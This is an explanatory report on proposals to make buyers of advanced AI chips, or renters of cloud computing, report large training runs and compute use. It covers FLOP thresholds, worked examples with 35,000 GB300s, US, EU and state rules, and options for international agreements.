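# Requiring Buyers of AI Chips to Report Large Training Runs and Compute Use

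## What is a training-run report, and why tie it to a chip sale?

A training-run report is a notice in which a company tells a government that it plans to train, is training or has trained an AI model using more than a set amount of computation. Some proposals would make reporting a condition of buying advanced AI chips, so buyers would have to agree to tell the supplier's government about their largest training runs. Most of the debate concerns the United States, because American firms design most of these chips.

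A company abroad might order 35,000 GB300s, a data-centre chip from the American designer Nvidia. That size is realistic, since the US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approvals for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each to G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia. Officials reviewing such an order can find out who owns the buyer, where its data centre is and how many chips will go into it, but they cannot learn from the order what the company will train.

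### Training, inference and the size of a run

The AI models at issue are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers (parameters) that together turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the computation that sets those numbers by passing huge amounts of text, images or other data through the network and adjusting them along the way. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, often in many copies at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which argues for governing AI through its hardware, explains that training takes more computation than any other step of development. NVIDIA markets the GB300's processor for both training and inference, so officials can infer little about a buyer's plans from the choice of chip.

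Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and its GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as much. FLOP is a total, unlike FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures a chip's speed.

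A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which some duty applies. Belfield argues that governments would rather regulate by what a model can do, but developers often learn that only after training or even after release, when someone may already have misused or stolen the model. The amount of computation is a rough stand-in for what the model can do, and a company can estimate it before training starts. A threshold also exempts everyone below it. Belfield notes that, until recently, governments heard of a new frontier model when its developer announced it or chose to tell them earlier.

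There is no agreed compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, only four of which give figures. Those four would ban training runs above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and three of them would also require a licence or monitoring above a lower threshold of 10^22 or 10^25 FLOP. The example here uses 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the 2023 US executive order on AI.

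### How long would 35,000 chips take?

The size of a run follows from four quantities:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

The share of peak is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The examples below assume 40%.

NVIDIA's page for the H100, an older chip commonly used as a standard for comparison, lists a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half the multiplications because the developer has set the numbers involved to zero. Ordinary training does not use the shortcut, so the relevant ("dense") speed is half as high, 989 trillion operations a second (989 TFLOP/s). At 40% of that speed, one H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour. A run of 10^26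 FLOP therefore takes about 70 million H100-hours, or about 32,500 H100s running for 90 days.

NVIDIA lists the speed of a rack of 72 GB300 chips as 360 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 720 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers, or 5 × 10^15 and 10 × 10^15 per chip. NVIDIA's technical description of the chip gives 10 × 10^15 as the sparse 8-bit speed and 5 × 10^15 as the dense one, so the 16-bit figure must also be sparse, and the dense 16-bit speed is about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% of that peak, 35,000 chips perform 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 operations in about 33 days.

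| Size of run (FLOP) | H100-hours | Time on 35,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 7,000 | 5 minutes |
| 10^24 | 700,000 | 8 hours |
| 10^25 | 7 million | 3.3 days |
| 10^26 | 70 million | 33 days |
| 10^27 | 700 million | 11 months |

The buyer in the example could thus repeat GPT-4's training in under a week. It might have to file several reports a day if the threshold were 10^22 operations, and could go years without filing any if it were 10^27. The day counts also depend on the number format and on what share of peak performance the company achieves. If it achieves only 30%, the 33 days become 44, and at 50% they become 26. Training with 8-bit numbers would take about 17 days at the same share of peak. None of this changes the threshold, which is measured in operations rather than time.

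The order is equivalent to about 88,000 H100s in 16-bit computing speed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so the order is less than half a percent of the total. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about one six-hundredth of that total. Belfield expected in 2024 that only a few companies would be capable of frontier runs, and that each would do one or two a year. That may still be true of frontier runs, but hardware alone no longer limits runs of 10^26 FLOP to a few companies. Belfield did intend the threshold to rise over time.

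### Before the run, after it, or every quarter

Proposals for "reporting" cover at least three different documents, and they do different jobs.

Advance notice lets an authority act before a training run starts. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require each state to notify the treaty's technical body in advance of any run above a monitoring threshold, whether the state or a company on its territory conducts it. But advance notice is only a forecast. A developer may stop a run early because the results are disappointing or extend it because they are good, and a run planned at 8 × 10^25 FLOP can end above 10^26.

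A report after the run can give the actual total, the number of chips and the dates, and an authority can use the formula above to check whether those figures agree. But it comes too late to prevent anything. It also has to specify what it counts, because developers usually train a model further after the main run. *How to Catch a GPU* lists limits on this "post-training" separately from limits on the total.

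A compute-use report periodically describes how a facility used its chips, by type of work or by customer, whether or not any run crossed a threshold. Belfield suggests that auditors of the largest data centres could receive detailed, anonymised usage reports as further evidence that nobody is conducting a large run without notice. These reports are useful because they show how much chip time is unaccounted for. Over a 90-day quarter, 35,000 GB300s supply about 76 million chip-hours, and a 10^26 run uses about 28 million of them. If a company truthfully accounts for 90% of its chip-hours, the remaining 8 million or so are too few for an undeclared run of that size within the quarter, but if it accounts for only 60%, the remaining 30 million are enough. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this reasoning compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

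Compute-use reports also reveal far more about a business than notices of single training runs do. A company that sells inference to banks and hospitals would have to describe that work too, at least in broad categories, to show that it was not training.

### Why ask at the point of sale

Sastry and colleagues base their case on chips being physical objects, unlike data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to copy and hard to withhold. A large run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips in a data centre with a heavy power supply. At Nvidia's stated maximum of 1,400 watts each, the 35,000 GB300s alone could draw 49 megawatts. A seller can also refuse to hand over a chip, and anyone can calculate total computing power by multiplying the number of chips by their speed.

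AI chips also come from few firms. Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* traces the advanced silicon in chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon to one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. Belfield compares the AI supply chain, where many steps have one to three manufacturers, with nuclear technology, where each good under international export control has between 6 and 59.

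The US government has no general power to order a company in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh to describe its training plans, but it does have power over chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants export licences for AI chips, which are permissions to send controlled items abroad. BIS can attach conditions to these licences, so a buyer that wants the chips can accept disclosure as one of the terms. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that American export law continues to apply to the chips after delivery, and that BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign firms by itself, though criminal cases depend on indictment and extradition.

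Belfield would restrict access to chips for both companies and states. A developer that refused oversight could not accumulate the chips for a frontier run, and a country without a certified system of regulation could not import advanced chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes something closer to a reporting condition in the narrow sense. It would attach end-use reporting to chip exports and treat a failure to report usage as a violation, with sanctions ranging from fines to the loss of export privileges and of updates to the chips' built-in software. The threat of losing updates matters because the buyer trains for years after the sale. Unless the buyer still needs something from the supplier, such as updates or the next generation of chips, the supplier's leverage weakens once the chips are delivered.

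Companies can also rent AI chips over the internet instead of buying them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. All of them except Meta rented computing to outside customers through public clouds, as well as using the chips themselves. A cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time during the contract, so a reporting condition is easier to enforce on a rental than on a sale.

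Buyers might also benefit. The United States restricts chip exports to whole countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that if governments could verify how buyers use exported chips, they could replace some of these bans with narrower rules, and chip companies could sell more.

Belfield concedes that the argument would be much weaker if more computation stopped producing better models, if better algorithms sharply cut the computation a model needs, or if developers learned to spread a training run over many small sites. It also assumes that the buyer has no comparable supplier elsewhere, and Sastry and colleagues list the incentive to find or build one among the risks of the approach.

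### Where the chips go and what they do

Avellar and Grunewald sort the checks on exported chips by whether they concern where the chips are, who has them, or what they are used for. Checks on location and users guard against diversion, the movement of chips to a place or party that the licence does not allow. A diversion condition might require the buyer to keep the 35,000 GB300s in one named data centre and not rent them to anyone on a list. A conduct condition limits what the chips are used for. It might ban training for weapons programmes or require approval for any run above 10^26 FLOP.

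A buyer can meet every condition meant to prevent diversion and still train a model that worries the supplier's government. For example, the company could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 33 days while the chips stay in the right building, under the right owner, with every serial number accounted for.

The newest American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has been in force since November 19. Its stated purpose is to undermine the ability of companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries to train advanced models on American chips, but no part of it depends on the size of a training run. Exporters need a licence for chips bound for a data centre anywhere in the world that gives such companies significant computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law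 firm's analysis, gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, an export-control measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. By Nvidia's figures, that is about 760 H100s, which would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Apart from an exemption for the recommender systems of shops and social media, the control depends on who the customer is and how much computing it gets.

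A reporting duty lies between the two kinds of condition. It concerns conduct, because the recipient must describe what it trains, but the recipient may still train whatever the law otherwise allows. It breaks the condition only by failing to report or by reporting falsely. This makes the duty easier to accept than a cap, and the supplier's government doesn't have to decide in advance which runs are dangerous. The duty may become stricter over time. Belfield expects advance notice to develop into compulsory risk assessment and eventually prior approval, and under the 2025 draft treaty the body that receives the reports can also order a pause in training.

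The reporting duty is also harder to check than a diversion condition. An inspector can confirm where chips are by reading their serial numbers, but the same visit reveals little about what the chips computed last month. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds this gap in the existing controls, which assume that someone can verify end use after the sale but don't provide a way to do it.

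## What did the 2023 US reporting rule require, and what became of it?

The US government has already tried to make companies report their training runs, but as domestic policy, never as a condition of a chip sale. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 (Federal Register 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers and owners of large computing clusters. It also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report on their foreign customers. BIS drafted both sets of rules in 2024, but President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before either became law.

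### What the order asked for

Section 4.2 of the order was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prepare American industry for national defence. The section covered companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

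A developer can't apply that definition to a model that doesn't exist yet, so the order set compute thresholds that applied until the Commerce Department chose its own technical conditions. They covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. By the arithmetic used earlier, 10^23 operations take about 70,000 H100-hours, or 100 H100s for a month, which a well-funded university laboratory might be able to run.

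Developers above the threshold had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. They also had to describe how they protected the training process and the weights from theft or sabotage.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's existence, location and computing power. The order thus required reports on both where chips are and what companies train with them. A cluster was covered if its machines were in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

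That last figure is equal to about 101,000 H100s at their dense 16-bit speed. At 40% of peak, such a cluster would finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days, so the two thresholds are reasonably consistent. But the order named no number format, which can determine whether a cluster crosses the threshold. The 35,000 GB300s in the earlier example reach about 8.8 × 10^19 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, just under the threshold, and 1.75 × 10^20 with 8-bit numbers, well over it.

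### The quarterly notices BIS proposed

On September 11, 2024, BIS published a proposed rule for a permanent reporting system (Federal Register, 2024). It would have covered "US persons", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law (including their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. G42 and Humain would not have had to report on chips they operated in their home countries.

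The limit follows from the rule's legal basis. BIS relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that lets the president demand information in order to study whether American industry can support national defence. BIS argued that makers of military vehicles, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need the most capable models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore has to know how many American companies can build such models and whether the models are reliable and secure enough for military use. The government also has to prepare for adversaries who use similar models for weapons, according to BIS. This reasoning supports a survey of domestic industry, but it would only weakly support a reporting duty for foreign chip buyers.

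Two activities would have triggered a notice. One was a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The other was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second. BIS changed the order's definition of a cluster in three ways:

- It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some slower clusters.
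- It left out the condition that the machines stand in a single data centre.
- It specified that the speed was "without sparsity", which settled an ambiguity worth a factor of two. BIS still didn't name a number format.

BIS also specified that one multiplication followed by one addition counts as two operations, as is usual in the industry. It would use a separate survey for models trained on biological data.

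By April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, each company above a threshold would email BIS to say which of these activities it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send the company questions, which it would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to resubmit incomplete answers and seven days to reply to requests for clarification. A company that had filed once and then had nothing further to report would confirm this every quarter for seven quarters before it could stop.

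BIS had to ask about the subjects in the executive order: training activities and their protection, ownership and security of the model weights, and red-team results. It could also ask about anything else related to safety, reliability or national security. The mandatory list did not include the number of chips or the dates of a run, but BIS could have asked for them as part of training activities.

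The six months' warning only covers runs that a company has already planned when a filing date arrives. Suppose an American company owned the 35,000 GB300s, decided on April 20 to train a model, started on May 1 and passed 10^26 operations on June 3. Its next notice would be due on July 15, six weeks after the run. Even if the company had announced the run on April 15 and started the next day, and BIS had sent its questions at once, the answers would have been due on May 15, four days before the run ended. This was less of a problem when BIS wrote the rule, because few companies had enough chips to do such a run in a month.

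The proposal was meant to keep the government informed and gave BIS no power to delay or forbid a training run. The reporting burden was light. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year answering, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

### Cloud companies reporting on their customers

The proposal closest to a condition on recipients came eight months earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on January 29, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained a large AI model on rented chips. It also had a different legal basis, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president wide powers over foreign transactions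 during a declared emergency, in this case one about cyberattacks.

A provider would have had 15 days to report a "covered transaction" after it happened or after learning of it. These transactions included any deal with a foreign person that "results or could result" in training a model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. In one of BIS's examples, a foreign company signs a contract to train such a model on an American provider's chips. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model. In a third, an American company agrees to train a smaller model for a foreign client, and the deal becomes reportable when the plans change after training has begun.

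The report itself would have been more useful for checking a run than the answers to BIS's later questionnaire. Besides the customer's name, address, ultimate owner, means of payment and internet addresses, the provider would state:

- the estimated number of operations in the run
- the expected start and completion dates
- the type of AI chip (the draft's wording is garbled, but this seems to be what it means)
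- how the weights would be protected, and any theft of weights or similar incident in the past four years

With the first three items, an official can use the formula for a run's size to estimate how many chips it needs. The provider's bills would show whether the customer had rented that many, so the government would have had a second record, held by a company with no part in the training.

The duty to report depended on "knowledge", but providers can't always see what their customers compute. BIS borrowed the term from export law, where it includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS asked for suggestions of warning signs that would create a presumption that a customer was training a large model, but didn't list any itself.

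The proposal came closest to a condition of supply in its rules for foreign resellers, which rent computing from an American provider and rent it out again. Under the draft, a reseller would have had to report its customers' training runs to the American provider within 15 days, and the provider would have had to pass the report to the Commerce Department within 30 days of the transaction. If a reseller failed to comply, the provider would first have asked it for an explanation and evidence that it had fixed the problem. If that didn't work, the provider would have had to cut the reseller off until it gave adequate assurances.

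The maximum civil fine for violating the rule was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A company that concealed a training run carried out under a $100 million contract could therefore have been fined $200 million. Wilful violations carried up to 20 years in prison.

Even so, the proposal would not have covered the order of 35,000 GB300s. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the proposal's definitions, which cover computing that an American company provides as a service. A foreign company that buys chips and trains on them isn't a cloud customer. If it rents them out, it still isn't a reseller, because a reseller must hold an account with an American provider. The proposal would therefore have covered a Saudi start-up renting chips from Amazon,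 but not one renting the same chips from Humain.

BIS also left the compute threshold to later "interpretive rules". Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the executive order's default covered a foreign customer's run only if it used more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. American developers had to report if they exceeded either threshold. A foreign customer's 33-day run on 35,000 rented GB300s would not have met the default criteria, at least when counting 16-bit operations.

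The duty applied to customers from every foreign country, including allies, but ITPro's *US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers* reported that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had named China as a particular focus. When BIS first consulted on cloud rules in 2021, some companies warned that foreign customers might move to non-American providers.

### One survey, then revocation

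BIS did collect some reports. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that the developers would have to share safety test results with the Commerce Department but didn't yet have to follow a common standard for the tests. BIS's press release for the later proposal, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls the January exercise a "pilot survey".

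The public knows very little about the answers. The Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish them unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. In its September proposal, BIS described the survey without naming the companies or giving the number of training runs. The survey is evidence that the US government can compel such reports from domestic companies at short notice. It is unknown whether the reports were accurate or whether officials did anything with them.

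The comment period on the September proposal ended on October 11, 2024. Trump revoked the order about three months later, and the quarterly notices never took effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes federal policy since then as largely voluntary. Revoking an executive order doesn't repeal the Defense Production Act, so the end of the programme was a policy choice and is little evidence of whether the legal theory would have survived a challenge.

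AGORA lists the cloud proposal as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy of the text from March 2025. Its identity checks also had a separate source of authority, Executive Order 13984 of January 2021, which directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify who their foreign customers are. A presidential notice of March 2025 on govinfo, the government's document archive, still lists that order among the measures against cyberattacks, but notes that Executive Order 14110 has been revoked. The revocation therefore removed the order that had called for reports on training runs but left the basis for the identity checks in place.

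Congress has shown interest in reviving the identity checks. A bill by the congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) would order the Commerce Department to issue such rules within 180 days, which suggests that the department has not finished its own. According to its title, the bill is meant to determine whether certain foreign entities are using American data centres to train AI models. But it sets no compute threshold and does not require anyone to describe a training run. Providers would have to verify their customers' identities and alert intelligence agencies if a customer had ties to a listed kind of foreign entity. These reports would cover users, as reports under existing export rules tend to.

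The Trump administration has since built its own system for advanced models, which starts at a later stage. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 asks companies to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order covers models based on their abilities in cyber operations, which officials assess with classified tests, and sets no compute threshold. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* points out that Biden's order compelled notice before training but didn't encourage companies to hand over the models themselves. The new order encourages them to do so, without compelling notice before training.

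People disagree about how voluntary this is. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers it voluntary in name only, because in June the administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had not published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. Either way, officials learn about a model once there is something to test, which may be months after the company committed its chips.

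### What developers must report today

The EU's AI Act imposes the strongest duty now in force to notify a government about training. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or of learning that the model will reach it. The Act's preamble explains that companies plan their computing in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. A company that notifies the Commission when it plans the run gives advance warning. But a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 3.3 days on 35,000 GB300s, so a company that counts the two weeks from crossing the threshold can file after the run is over.

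The EU's AI Act reaches foreign companies another way, by applying to anyone who places a model on the European market. A developer in Abu Dhabi that sells a model in Europe therefore has to notify the Commission, regardless of who made its chips. Developers must also record how much computation, time and energy they used to train a model, and give these figures to the Commission's AI Office on request. They don't need the Commission's approval before starting a run.

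California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the order's threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards it. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it begins a run of that size, but it doesn't have to tell the state that the run has begun. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

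New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The state will learn from registration which companies are large developers, but not when one of them starts a training run.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Notice of a training run? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
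| BIS proposal, September 2024 | 10^26 FLOP | Yes, every quarter, for plans up to six months ahead | Proposed only |
| Cloud-customer proposal, January 2024 | Left to later rules | Yes, from the cloud provider within 15 days | Proposed only |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Yes, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing the model will | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | No; frameworks, model reports and incident reports | In force |
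| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | No; registration, frameworks and incident reports | From January 2027 |

None of the laws in the table depends on who supplied the chips. If a company in Riyadh bought 35,000 GB300s, used 10^26 FLOP to train a model for Saudi customers, and never offered it in Europe, none of these laws would require the company to notify anyone of the run.

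## How could a chip or cloud sale be made to depend on reporting?

The company in Riyadh would have to file a report if it had agreed to do so as a condition of getting the chips. A supplier's government could write that condition in five legal forms.

| Legal form | Who owes the report | Who receives it | When the duty ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term in an export licence | The buyer | The licensing authority | On a date in the licence, or when the buyer gives up the chips |
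| Standing authorisation for an approved data centre | The data centre's operator | The licensing authority | When the operator leaves the scheme or loses its approval |
| Assurance between governments | The buyer's government, which collects reports from companies | The supplier's government | When the agreement expires or one side withdraws |
| Clause in a cloud contract | The customer | The cloud provider, the government or both | When the rental ends |
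| Rule shared by supplier states | The buyer's government | An international body | When the country leaves, or when the chips no longer exist |

### Licences and standing approvals

BIS already attaches conditions to export licences, so it could make reporting a licence condition without a new institution. BIS issues the licence to the exporter, which has to tell the buyer about any conditions that apply to the buyer. A condition on training would have to bind the buyer directly, because a chip seller doesn't know what its customers train. The condition would also need its own end date, because American export licences normally last four years and a buyer may run its chips for longer. The buyer may also sell the chips to someone who never agreed to report.

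The government could make reporting a condition of a standing authorisation, under which it vets a data-centre operator once and exporters can then supply that operator without a separate licence for each order. BIS opened its scheme for such "validated end users" to data centres in 2024. An operator that stopped reporting would lose all later shipments, which would matter most to a company that plans to keep expanding. But an operator that rents out its chips may know no more about its customers' training runs than the chip seller does, so it would have to require reports from them.

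The most direct proposal for tying sales to reporting is the end-use reporting in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Others would attach different terms to the sale. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, wanted the United States to sell its most advanced chips only to buyers that accept minimum standards (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*). The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended building more secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to stop those countries from overtaking the American lead in AI computing. Because that aim concerns how much computing power the two countries have, a count of chips would serve it better than a report on training runs.

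### Promises between governments

An assurance between governments makes the state, rather than the company, responsible for reporting. The buyer's government promises to collect reports and pass them on, and it usually needs a domestic law to make companies comply. The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the United States, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and then passed a law in 1998 to bind private companies to it. It also describes how Taiwan, which is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, accepts nuclear inspections through a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A chip buyer's government could likewise accept reporting duties without joining a treaty.

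Companies may prefer this form because they answer to their own government rather than a foreign agency. But the supplier then gets its information second-hand, possibly from a government with a stake in the developer. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, for example, set up Humain. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) warns that states may regulate their own AI projects less strictly than private ones and may be lenient with companies they regard as national champions.

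### Cloud contracts

Egan and Heim proposed that American cloud providers check the identity and owners of any customer renting more than a threshold amount of computing, initially set at about the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Providers would report a customer to the government only if it matched a "high-risk" profile, for example because its funding was unclear or it wanted far more computing than leading models need. Access would therefore depend on passing identity checks, and the government would not be told about most training runs. Egan and Heim add that the government could later use the same checks to enforce other rules.

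Providers already count chip-hours to bill customers, so they could warn a customer at 50% and 80% of the threshold and cut it off at 100% if it had not passed the checks. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and 35,000 rented GB300s, the warnings would come after about 17 and 26 days, leaving the customer about a week after the second warning to comply. But chip-hours cover more than the final training run. Egan and Heim estimate that developers may use two to four times as much computing in total, because they repeat and refine their work. A customer could therefore reach 10^26 FLOP while developing a model whose final run takes only 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25.

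In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) suggest a stricter version. Regulation could forbid a provider to supply the computing for a run above the threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government. Supply would then depend on a report made before the run, whereas under BIS's January 2024 proposal a provider would have reported a customer's run but could have let it go ahead. The provider would not have to read the developer's notice, only see proof that it was sent.

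Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to companies that train in their own data centres. Otherwise a large technology company could avoid the rules by describing its computing as internal use.

### A rule shared by supplier states

A condition set by one country is easy to avoid if another sells comparable chips without it. Belfield therefore proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which supplier states would jointly withhold advanced chips from any country whose regulation an international AI agency had not certified. Belfield expects a small group of states to be enough, because the companies that matter are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A country that lost access could regain it by complying again.

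Under this plan, chip supply would depend indirectly on training reports. Companies would notify their own governments of frontier training runs, and the agency would judge whether each country's system worked. A country would not necessarily lose its chip supply because one company missed a report.

O'Keefe's plan has a similar structure but no specific reporting condition. Members would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and coordinate export controls against non-members. They would monitor the companies that use the most cloud computing, and a member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier AI hardware and software. To keep its supply, a country would have to regulate safety in general, and O'Keefe leaves the content of the standards open.

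### The 2025 draft agreement

The strictest condition is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted. They believe that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would probably cause human extinction. Under their draft, only member countries could own AI chips in significant numbers, and members would have to accept the following limits:

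- Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For further training of an existing model, the limit would be 10^23.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need a report, approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would need no report.
- Members would register any cluster with the computing power of more than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility.

These limits are very low by current standards. The drafters counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Seven of the 35,000 GB300s in the earlier example are enough to require registration, and all 35,000 would reach the 10^24 FLOP ban in eight hours. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of peak would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. (The drafters' estimate of about a week for 10^22 would require the chips to run at full 16-bit speed.) The registration limit therefore makes a banned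 run on a single unregistered cluster impractically slow.

The draft also specifies how to count operations in different number formats. Developers would use the higher of the actual number of operations and the 16-bit equivalent, so training with 8-bit numbers would not lower their count.

The advance report to the agreement's technical body would include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP, which is much more than BIS asked for in 2024. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body's staff would read sensitive data under supervision, with a log of who had seen it, and inspectors could not remove data or storage devices. But the technical body would share information about declared runs with the American and Chinese governments, so a Saudi developer would be reporting to two rival powers.

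Each member would report its chips separately, by submitting a register of its clusters within 120 days and updating it at least every 90 days. The register would give the location, type, number, serial numbers and network connections of the chips. The member would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips and wait for approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until the technical body had certified their destruction. The duty to report a chip would therefore have a clear end, which a condition in an export licence may lack.

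The drafters call their numbers guesses and acknowledge that there is no political will for such an agreement. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding the stricter rules in stages.

### What happens if the reports stop?

A buyer that stops reporting still has working chips, but the supplier's government can withhold later shipments, cut off servicing, impose penalties or, if the chips allow it, let a built-in licence expire. A cloud provider can suspend service to a customer that stops reporting.

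**Later shipments.** Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them obsolete, so a company that loses access to new ones can't stay at the frontier. This is a good argument about competitiveness but a weaker one about risk. When the 35,000 GB300s are three years old, they will still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 33 days, and better algorithms will let a run of that size produce a more capable model. The 2025 draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a 33-day run three years from now would produce a model that would take 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods. A buyer content to stay behind the leaders could therefore stop reporting and still train increasingly capable models.

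The supplier can keep more leverage by delivering in instalments. If the order arrived in seven batches of 5,000 chips, the buyer would need nearly eight months to reach 10^26 FLOP with the first batch alone, and would have to keep reporting to get the rest. This leverage ends with the last delivery unless the buyer wants another order. O'Keefe raises a similar problem with sharing computing among members of an agreement, since a country could leave and keep what it had received.

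**Servicing.** A buyer that loses servicing can't easily replace failed parts, fix security flaws or get new software to run well on its chips. These problems build up slowly, and few would interrupt a month-long training run. Withholding updates would also do little to a buyer that doesn't want them. Similarly, the 2025 draft points out that owners could decline to install controls delivered through updates to a chip's built-in software.

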